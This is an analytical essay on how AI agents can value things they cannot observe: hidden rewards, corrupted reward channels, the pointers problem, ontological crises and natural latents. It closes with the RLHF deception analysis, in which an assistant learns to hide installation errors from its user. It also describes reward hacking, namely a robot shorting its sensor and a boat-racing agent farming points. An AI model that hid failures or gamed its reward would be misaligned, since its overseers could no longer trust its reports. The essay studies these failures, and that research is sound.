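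Now the designer learns that the chance of a wedged needle was actually 0.5, and corrects the agent's prior. The probability that the tank is full becomes 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. An agent whose utility depends on the water now values leaving at 0.889 and lifting the lid at 0.889 + 0.111 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.928, so it lifts the lid. An agent with the old list of history utilities still values leaving at 0.976, so it leaves. The designer could compute a new list, but would need the utility of the water to do so.

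If the agent had learned about the vandal from something it saw, such as footprints, it would not need a new list, because the old list already covers histories with footprints. The two agents behave differently only when a correction comes from outside the prior.

### Regret

The proof is about expected utility, which an agent computes from its own prior. Researchers who study learning often use a more demanding measure, regret, which is how much less utility an agent gets than one that knows the true environment from the start. Bayesian regret is the average of this shortfall over the environments in the prior.

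Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) shows that the rewriting preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret. The paper concerns agents that pursue things they don't directly perceive, such as Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice doesn't see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

To show what the rewriting loses, Kosoy describes an agent with two actions that always makes the same observation. It starts in a state worth 1/2. In one possible world, the first action always leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. In the other world, the effects are swapped. If the two worlds are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, because the agent can't learn which world it is in.

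If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, the agent's expected total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A reference agent that knew which world it was in would get 0.5 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. The agent's regret is therefore 4.5.

After the rewrite, every history has a reward of 1/2, since that is always the expected value of the hidden state. No agent, including the reference agent, can get more than 5, so the regret is 0. The agent is still guessing, even though the problem seems to have been solved. Kosoy explains that the rewritten reference agent knows how the environment's observations behave but has to compute its reward as if it didn't know which world it was in.

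The shortfall also doesn't shrink with experience. As the agent becomes more patient, giving later rewards almost as much weight as present ones, its average regret per step approaches 1/2. Researchers usually call a problem learnable if this average approaches zero.

Kosoy also objects that the rewritten reward is more complicated than the original, so a general-purpose learning method that ignores where that reward came from may need far more computation.

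### States that some experiment could distinguish

Kosoy's example is hopeless because the agent assigns different values to two states that no experiment can tell apart. She therefore proposes defining states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies the probability of each observation after each action, and the instrumental state that follows each action and observation. Two situations that would give the same probabilities of observations under every policy are the same instrumental state.

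A reward function on these states must be continuous, and it must give a mixture of states the corresponding average of their rewards. For example, if one state is worth 0.2 and another 0.8, an even mixture must be worth 0.5. No experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between the two states, so giving the mixture any other value would again make the reward depend on something undetectable.

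Kosoy's main theorem is that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the experiment consists of a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a rule that gives its observations a score between −2 and 2. The average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment of this kind with bounded scores defines an acceptable reward function.

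Suppose an agent values a battery at the average of the chance that it will start a pump and the chance that it will light a lamp. Trying either one drains the battery, so the agent cannot try both. But it can toss a coin to choose one, and score 1 if the battery works and 0 if it doesn't. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the battery's value and the average score are both 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. A single score is weak evidence of a battery's value, and the test destroys what the agent valued. The theorem shows only that the average score would equal the value.

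In Kosoy's illustration, an AI called Clippy wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. Levers outside the box control machinery that can bend scrap metal, and mice inside wreck things. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery thrash and ruin whatever it has made. Clippy can learn by experimenting with the levers and occasionally looking. But to have paperclips most of the time, it must keep the shutter closed, so it can't see them. Clippy's preference is clearly about the paperclips, and it can still learn how to satisfy that preference.

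The reward can also be hidden even when the agent can see the state. Another of Kosoy's agents sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver until it has weighed some.

For problems like this, in which the agent can see the state but must learn what follows from it, Kosoy proves that average regret approaches zero. Her algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then runs a reward experiment before picking again. The result requires that the experiments have a limited expected length and that the environment contain no traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from. Learning is also slower than with visible rewards. Ignoring a slowly changing factor, a thousandfold increase in patience cuts the bound on regret about tenfold, compared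 with about 32-fold when rewards are visible.

Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the history so far. An agent can estimate these too, but only if it remembers the history. These rewards have the same weakness as Dewey's construction, because for any prior and any policy, some reward of this kind makes the policy optimal. She therefore thinks rewards that depend only on instrumental states are a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

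Later researchers have studied agents that see their rewards only some of the time. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent may have to press a button, carry a special item or stay where there are instruments to see its reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin or a large one, but it sees what a coin is worth only after it has pressed a button. A common way to explore is to assume that anything untested is excellent. An agent that does this keeps taking the small coin, which is fewer steps away, and never learns that the large one is better. To learn this, it would first have to press the button, which earns it nothing in itself. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, the rewards are never observable.

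### Wishes that nothing could test

Kosoy compares the states in her hopeless example to a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition affect nothing anyone could observe. Her restriction excludes a preference about the monster's health but allows a wish for a stranger on a train to recover, since someone could track him down and ask.

People seem to have wishes whose fulfillment no experiment could test. Suppose a woman wants her dead grandmother to be at peace in an afterlife from which no sign ever comes. Whether her wish is fulfilled depends on whether her grandmother is at peace, but the two possibilities are the same instrumental state, so every reward function Kosoy allows must score them equally. The same would be true of Nell's wish that her friend Tom have a mind, if the alternative were an unconscious puppet that behaved like Tom under every possible test.

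The restriction is therefore a poor account of what people can want, but it works better as a condition for learning how to get it. If the woman thinks prayer is more likely to help her grandmother than to harm her, she has a reason to pray, which is consistent with expected utility theory. But she will never learn whether she was right. In Kosoy's two-world example, an agent that gave the first world a probability of 0.7 should always take the first action, and after a million steps the probability would still be 0.7.

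Facts about the past are a harder case. A man may care whether his friend died without pain. If every trace of the death has disappeared, an instrumental state cannot record whether it was painful, because such states describe only what could happen next. But if the man was there, a reward that also depends on the history can take account of what he saw, for as long as he remembers it.

### An agent that dies for its goal

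Someone who gives up her life to save another person won't see whether it worked. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. When assassins open fire, the robot can stop the bullets only by blocking them with its body, which will destroy it. This could be the robot's best action, but the formalism has trouble representing it because actions and observations are assumed to go on forever.

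One could add a special observation that the agent never receives before its death and always receives afterwards. All deaths would then be the same instrumental state, with a single fixed reward. Suppose the client survives with probability 0.9 if the robot blocks the bullets and 0.2 if it stands aside. A robot whose reward depends only on the client's survival should block them. But if death has a fixed reward of 0, the robot stands aside. If the reward is 0.5, the robot blocks the bullets, and would do so even if that cut the client's chance of survival to 0.1.

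Kosoy considers several repairs. In one, the robot might expect to carry on as a "ghost" that watches the world but cannot affect it. An AI connected to a camera could come to expect this if the simplest way to predict its video was to assume that the video continues after the AI shuts down. Deaths with different results would then look different to the robot, but Kosoy thinks this repair is too fragile to rely on.

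Another option is to allow many dead states that look the same but have different rewards. The robot can then value a death that saves its client above one that doesn't, but it is no longer guaranteed to learn to act well.

The rewriting makes this second option look less strange. Given what the robot knows, the history in which it blocks the bullets and then observes nothing more has an expected utility of 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions can assign values to histories that end, including this one. The robot can choose to sacrifice itself without difficulty, but it cannot learn whether the sacrifice worked because it will be dead.

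Kosoy's last suggestion is to give the agent an external advisor who knows about dangers the agent could not safely explore. She hopes combining such an advisor with her reward functions would let a robot learn when to sacrifice itself, though she leaves the proof for later. Such an agent would also help shut itself down if the advisor recommended it. She speculates that people who die for others are likewise following society's "advice" about a world without them. This would explain sacrifice by one person but not by humanity as a whole.

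Advice is probably not the main explanation in simple cases. A mother who pushes her child out of the path of a car can predict that the child will live, much as she can predict what happens in a room she has left. She has never observed the world after her own death, but she knows a lot about cars and about what happens after other people die. The robot could similarly study records of other bodyguards.

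### When the reward signal is wrong

So far, the reward has been hidden, but an agent may instead receive a number that is supposed to be its reward and is sometimes false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and adds a corruption function Cₛ that turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. In another, which really happened, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

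Unlike ordinary noise, errors like these don't average out with experience. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Both readings may be right, or both may be wrong, with true rewards of 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the robot spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, it earns 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. It could have earned 100 in either case, so its regrets are 30 and 70. However it divides its time between the two rooms, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

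The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same things. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both, and any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. Kosoy's two worlds are one such pair.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if corruption can take any form, the observed reward is no evidence of the true one. Their next result is more troubling, because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. In some classes of environments that meet these conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward has almost the worst possible regret, and so does an agent that maximises expected true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

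Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the states are corrupt. After exploring them all, the agent that cares about true reward stays in whichever state it thinks best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1, and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step and never finds out.

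Caring about the right quantity is therefore not enough to guarantee success. But the theorem concerns the worst environment in the class, and an agent that rightly thinks corruption is rare may do well in most of the others. The agent's choice is still the best available according to its own prior.

### Feedback about other states

In these examples, the agent learns about the reward of a state only when it is in that state. If the reward it observes in the shower is false, it can't discover this from any other state. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another.

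In their simplest example, there are two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that it gets false reports in at most one of them. In the table, the first number in each pair is the reward of state 1 and the second is the reward of state 2:

| What the agent can learn about | Report in state 1 | Report in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
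| The current state only | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can tell that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other rewards would require both reports to be false, and it knows that at most one is false. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0).

More generally, suppose the agent gets false reports in at most q states. It can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can check each one either from a state it knows is safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward and a majority vote finds it. If the agent maximises expected true reward, its average regret then approaches zero.

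An agent can get this kind of feedback by watching an expert whose choices show which outcomes are better, reading stories about situations it has never been in, or receiving an occasional careful evaluation of some situation from a human supervisor. If the tank's owner evaluated the plan "wedge the needle and leave the tank empty" from his office, a wedged needle in the pump room would not affect his answer. The bodyguard robot could also learn from such feedback about outcomes it would not survive to see.

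The result depends on the assumption that errors are determined by where the agent is, not by which state it is asking about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for human judgement, because a supervisor who is wrong about a situation will probably be wrong about it wherever the agent is. If five inspectors all mistake foam for water, a majority vote among them will be wrong too. If every report could be false in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again.

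An agent also has to act on what such feedback reveals. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave language models a single verified record to help them determine whether their reward channel was corrupt. The models were better at recognising a corrupt channel than at confirming that a channel was sound, partly because one contradiction proves a channel unreliable, while one match leaves open that it is wrong elsewhere. But the models also sometimes stated the correct reasoning and then chose the immediate reward.

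## Values stated in one model of the world and pursued in another

An agent that cares about the water in a tank needs a model of the world that includes water. An AI that works for people plans with its own model, but people state what they want in terms of theirs. Hibbard's agent faced a simple version of this problem when it had to match a designer's description to part of the model it had learned.

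### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. One world has a mass killing in a remote country that the pictures don't show, so she ranks it as high as a similar world without the killing, although she would much rather live in the peaceful one. Other pictures show news reports about mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news.

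The AI has learned how she estimates the value of a world and has mistaken this for what she values. Wentworth later added the example of people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque on a spacecraft, which then leaves the solar system. They would be unhappy if someone left their names off, but they might never find out. Expected utility theory allows for this preference, as it does for wanting a dead grandmother to be at peace.

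People can also value things they never think about. Suppose a man's utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, with one term for each person in the world. If a decision affects only the third person, he can compare f(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. He may therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating how happy she is, because nothing he does affects her in a way he could predict. An AI therefore cannot learn from his choices how much he cares about her.

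The problem is hard because these are latent variables. A person infers that there are trees, cars and happy people from the light that reaches her eyes. An AI with a better model might describe the same scene in terms of cells or molecules, and have no variable for happiness. If it adopts her model, it will make worse predictions and its plans will go wrong, but if it keeps its own, her utility function has nothing to apply to, so it needs a translation. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to explain what makes them correspond.

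Some variables in a person's model of the world may correspond to nothing in the world itself. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. Wentworth concludes that talk of her values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

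The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. This would work if people could foresee all of an action's consequences, but they can't. Some actions don't fit their models of the world at all. A medieval farmer, for example, could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

A single agent has the same problem when it replaces its own model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell which states it wants.

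De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s′, the map gives a probability φ(s | s′) to every old state s. The agent's new utility function is

U′(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) × U(s).

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map that goes from the old model to the new one. The two maps should make it possible to use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The models should also predict the same observations after translation. A search program looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, which de Blanc measures with Kullback–Leibler divergence.

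He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map the program found, and what the map does to de Blanc's goal and to a different goal, on which each square further right is worth 1 more:

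| New square | Matching old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

These answers are sensible, but de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the program converged on different maps in different runs, and de Blanc reports the best of ten.

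A more basic weakness is that the method compares only the structure of the two models and deliberately ignores what their states represent. Suppose a woman thinks a ghost lives in her house. She believes that the house creaks when the ghost is troubled, and that closing the shutters usually calms it. She then learns that there is no ghost, and that the creaking comes from draughts, which closed shutters usually stop. The two models match state for state, so the best map turns "no draught" into "contented ghost". A robot that used this map would close the shutters and count the ghost as content. The woman may enjoy the quiet, but her wish for the ghost to be content has not been fulfilled, because there is no ghost.

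The same kind of matching gives the right result for temperature, since a quantum physicist who wants a warm room wants the same thing as a classical physicist who wants one. De Blanc's method produces a translation whether or not the old variable has a real counterpart, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### Variables that different minds share

Wentworth thinks that many everyday variables are more like temperature than like ghosts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. Even an alien, he suggests, could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the hypothesis before arguing against it.

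Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that another's model contains its variable. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but they explain them with different latent variables. Each one's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

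- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's variable Λ is natural, X₁ and X₂ each contain its value. Bob's variable must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so it contains the value of Λ too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be certain only if Λ can be recovered from each of them.

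Their main example is a gas in a closed container. Any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you almost nothing about a distant one. The bias of a die is similar when X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ the next 500. The theorem also holds approximately. For example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most of the first batch came up heads. Someone who saw only the second batch could nearly always tell what she noted, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. (A fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.) By the theorem, someone who knew only the bias would have an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

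Suppose the water tank has two dials, each with its own small random error. The water level is then approximately a natural latent. An AI that predicts the dials as well as the owner does, and can explain why they agree, must have something in its model that determines the level. But suppose a single float drives both dials, and it sometimes sticks. The dials now agree because of the float, so the natural latent is the float's position. The theorem guarantees a translation for the float's position but not for the water level. The owner would need to include an observation that depends on the water in some other way, such as the weight of the tank.

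The theorem also doesn't supply the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which variables.

It is unclear how many of the things people value are natural latents. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that the state of a single atom in a dog is equally compatible with the atom being part of a cat or an elephant, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition at that scale. Using larger pieces of the dog mostly solves this, but values are harder. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One reader replied that even chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asked about honesty. People don't think of an ant trap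 as dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard themselves as communicating with ants, and a far more capable AI might think of people the same way.

There is evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that engineers can merge separately trained neural networks, and that these networks seem to represent many concepts people recognise. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) accept that artificial networks and brains show striking similarities but dispute the inference that all sufficiently capable systems will represent the world in the same way. ("Umwelt" is a biologist's word for the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it.) Networks that learn from human text and photographs would probably pick up human concepts even if those concepts were not natural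 in Wentworth's sense. That should help with translating between people and such networks, but it is weak evidence that a system that learned mainly from something else would share human concepts.

As of the end of 2025, Wentworth's view in *The Plan* was that natural latents identify what information a high-level description has to contain, but not how to represent that information or what laws connect the variables. He considered how trained networks store it a wide open question.

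Meanwhile, Sam Eisenstat had developed a related theory called condensation, in which a model can have many latent variables, each attached to the observations it helps explain. In an example from Gillen and Chiang's *A summary of condensation* (2026), data points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a variable for the centre of each cluster and a more general one for the centre of each group. If two models organise the data perfectly, they agree about every concept, where a concept is a variable together with the more general ones above it. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result.

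Perfect organisation is rare, and *Research directions in condensation* calls for examples less artificial than its dice. It also describes a random walk that two models divide into stretches at different points. No variable in one model matches a single variable in the other, but you can work out each variable from a few in the other model. People's concepts may relate to an AI's variables in a similar way. If "friendship" corresponded to five of an AI's variables, the AI could still pursue it.

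### Using people's beliefs as well as their utilities

Demski doubts that an AI should look for the most faithful translation, because there may not be a good one, and the AI should not then settle for the least bad. His example is depression, which many people think of as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that understood all the links between the symptoms might have no variable for depression. It would be a mistake for the AI either to try to convince people that they were cured or to go back to their cruder model.

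Demski proposes that the AI should adopt people's beliefs along with their utility function, including their beliefs about what makes a model better. Someone can think that a brilliant psychiatrist is a better judge of depression than she is, and she can likewise come to think that an AI's estimates track what she cares about more closely than her own do. The AI should then use the models she would trust on reflection. In her review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy agrees that the AI should use the person's prior, so that running the AI is rational from that person's point of view.

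Suppose a woman gives ghosts a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if they exist, burning incense will make them happy. She assigns a utility of 1 to making them happy and −0.1 to burning the incense. An AI that combined her utility function with its own prior of 0.001 for ghosts would not burn any. An AI that started from her prior would, before seeing further evidence, value burning incense at 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, and would burn it. If it then investigated the noises in her attic and made observations that were 1,000 times as likely without ghosts as with them, the probability would fall to about 0.001, and it would stop. But if ghosts as she imagines them leave no traces, no observation will change the probability, and the AI will keep burning incense.

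Demski also considers someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learned there were no ghosts, she would eventually find some other way to live, but she might not trust her first reaction. An AI that predicted this reaction and treated it as her real values would be doing her a disservice. She would want to think it over, perhaps with help. This seems right, though it makes the AI's goal depend on how she reflects, and two equally careful conversations could leave her with different values.

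If the AI starts with the same prior as the person, it is puzzling how it could do better than she does. Kosoy answers that the AI has different sensors and can take different actions. For example, it can run programs on a computer, which in effect lets it consider hypotheses too complicated for her.

### A loose model that every hypothesis refines

Kosoy's own proposal avoids having to translate after the fact. The agent has a fixed "ontological model", which contains the things its utility function refers to but leaves many of the probabilities open. Every hypothesis the agent considers must be a more detailed version of this model and come with a map ι from the hypothesis's states to the fixed model's states. If r is the reward function on the fixed model, the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

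For the tank, the fixed model might have two states, full and empty, and give repairing the pump a probability between 0.5 and 1 of filling the tank. One hypothesis could describe the pump's valves and put the probability at 0.8. Another could describe every molecule and put it at 0.83. Both have a map that classifies each of their states as full or empty, so the agent can switch from one to the other without losing its goal. Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that have such a map, so it doesn't need to find one after changing its mind, as de Blanc's agent does.

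The drawback is that the agent can never give up the fixed model. If the model includes ghosts, so does every hypothesis, unless the designer included a state without them. Kosoy also leaves open what such an agent can learn when no observation distinguishes two hypotheses. The hypotheses might describe every molecule identically and differ only in their maps, one of which classifies a tank of foam as full and the other as empty. Whether the agent treats the tank as full would then depend on its prior. A more detailed fixed model would help, for example one in which people can drink what is in a full tank.

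*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, ties utility to computations. Each hypothesis can have its own kind of physical states, and a mathematical operation called the "bridge transform" determines roughly which computations the physical universe is running. Because the same computation can run on particles, fields or something nobody has thought of, a utility function on computations still applies when the model of physics changes. If a boy's mind is a computation, his mother's wish that he be happy is a wish about which computations run, and it doesn't depend on what his atoms turn out to be.

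It is less obvious how this applies to names on a plaque. Supporters can appeal to the view behind the theory, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes as the idea that a thing exists if some part of the universe carries out a particular computation. Few of the people who paid for the plaque would describe their wish in terms of computations. The original theory also had a "monotonicity requirement", under which running an additional computation could never make things worse, so an agent that met it could not want there to be less suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this requirement with new definitions, but Kosoy has said she is unsure whether it is reasonable to apply the theory to people at all.

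### Knowing what a word refers to

All this may seem unnecessary now that AI systems are trained on so much human writing. If you ask a current language model whether a company that secretly left the names off a plaque gave its customers what they wanted, it will answer no. It doesn't need a theorem to recognize that the customers cared about the names. An AI capable enough to be dangerous would presumably understand such things at least as well as people do.

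This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would fail to understand what people mean, but a weaker one to the pointers problem, because an AI can know what a word refers to without pursuing it. A commenter on *The Plan* makes a similar point about the concept of what people would want if they were wiser and had thought for longer. The commenter finds it hard to see how designers would direct an AI's planning towards this concept, even if the AI had learned it.

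Wentworth hopes to do this by finding a suitable concept inside a trained AI and redirecting its planning to that concept. The designers need to pick out the right concept. An AI that looks after a water tank will probably represent both how much water is in the tank and how much its owner would report. These agree in ordinary cases, so examples of good and bad outcomes may not show which of them the designers have found. Getting a model to report the actual amount, rather than the amount its owner would report, is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

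The AI's understanding also has gaps where people's own understanding does. It may know everything people have said about depression and still be unable to determine from it whether a patient who has lost three of her five symptoms counts as cured.

### Whether this is still valuing the world

If people value variables in their own models, it may seem that they don't value the world. Statisticians have long argued about a similar question. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". In his view, saying that several tests measure verbal ability is only a short way of saying that their scores correlate. A father who wanted his daughter to have more verbal ability would then really want a certain pattern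 in her scores. And if the variable doesn't exist outside the model, nothing outside the model could be what he values.

The opposing argument is that people use a model to think about the world, and usually aren't thinking about the model itself. In 1750 nobody's model of water included H₂O, but on the view that the Twin Earth example supports, people who wanted water wanted H₂O. When their models improved, they still wanted the same thing and described it better. The plaque is also a problem for Everitt's view. The customers will observe the same things whether or not their names are on it, so if the variable contained nothing beyond their observations, there would be nothing for them to prefer. Everitt may be right about test scores, where researchers sometimes invent a factor just to summarise the data, but that doesn't make every latent variable a summary.

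The ghost example doesn't show that people value only their models either. A desire that the ghosts be happy is satisfied only if there are happy ghosts. There are none, so it is unsatisfied, like a child's wish to ride a unicorn. Both wishes are about the world, even though the world can't fulfill them, so Wentworth's term "type error" seems too strong for this case. The woman might instead want any ghosts there are to be happy, in which case she already has what she wants. An AI helping her would have to find out which she means, but making her believe that the ghosts were happy wouldn't help in either case.

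Depression better supports the view that the model matters. People could know all the facts about a patient's symptoms and how they affect one another, and still not have decided which combinations count as being well. Her wish to be well is about her actual condition, but her present concept of being well may not determine which conditions would fulfil it, and a more accurate model of her brain would not settle the question.

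## Models trained on what overseers can see

If an AI looks after a water tank, training generally rewards it according to what the tank's owner reports, because the training process has no other access to the water. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two of a model's attempts at a task and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass, often replaces the people.

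Either way, the reward can depend only on what the rater or the check detects. Two programs that pass every test get the same reward, even if one solves the problem and the other looks up the expected answers in a file. If the lookup is easier to write, the model will succeed with it more often, and training will reinforce it. The rater may care only about whether the software works, but she has to judge it by what she sees, so the model is trained on her opinion of how the results look.

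### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model in this situation. Let s be a full sequence of world states, G(s) its real value to the rater, and O(s) the part she observes. From O(s) she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have happened. To her, the sequence appears to be worth

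G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

She usually chooses the attempt that looks better, and more reliably when the difference is large. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs instead of G and trains the model to maximise G_obs. The model ends up like the agent that scored its own later beliefs and took the belief pill, except that the beliefs being scored are hers.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can stop error messages from reaching the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

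Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, skipping is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because she will waste time tracking it down. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 0.25 chance of a hidden failure, so an empty log appears to be worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

| What the assistant does | Real value | Apparent value |
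|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the user thought a hidden failure was more than 50 percent likely, they would rate an empty log below an error message, and the assistant would learn to log normally. In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

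Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the policy that RLHF produces with the policy that is really best:

- In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average, and it looks better to her.
- In overjustification, the policy makes the rater underestimate its results by less on average, but its real value is lower.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Half the time, the user sees an empty log that appears to be worth −1 when the true value is −4, so she overestimates it by 1.5 on average. The definition doesn't mention intentions, and an assistant could learn to hide errors simply because attempts without error messages got better ratings.

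A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her one weekly hour with her supervisor proving how hard she has worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In the software example, the assistant tries to install another package, NumPy, and succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 and a failure −2. Normal logging records only errors, so a success leaves an empty log. The assistant can instead produce a long, detailed log, but the user dislikes these, so a success is then worth only 5. If the user gives an empty log a 0.1 chance of meaning success, and otherwise assumes that the assistant did nothing, normal logging is worth 2 but appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.7. Detailed logging is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5 and appears to be worth the same, so the assistant learns to produce detailed logs. Trusting the assistant more would not solve the problem. If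 the user gave an empty log a 0.9 chance of meaning success, skipping the installation would appear to be worth 5.4, and the assistant would learn to do nothing.

When RLHF prefers a policy that is worse than the best one, at least one of the two failures must occur. For any policy, the apparent value J_obs equals the real value J plus the average overestimate E⁺ minus the average underestimate E⁻:

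J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The result assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

It also assumes that the rater doesn't know the model's policy, which is usually the case. If the user knew that the assistant always hid errors, she could infer from an empty log that the installation had failed. Hiding errors would then appear to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, which is its real value.

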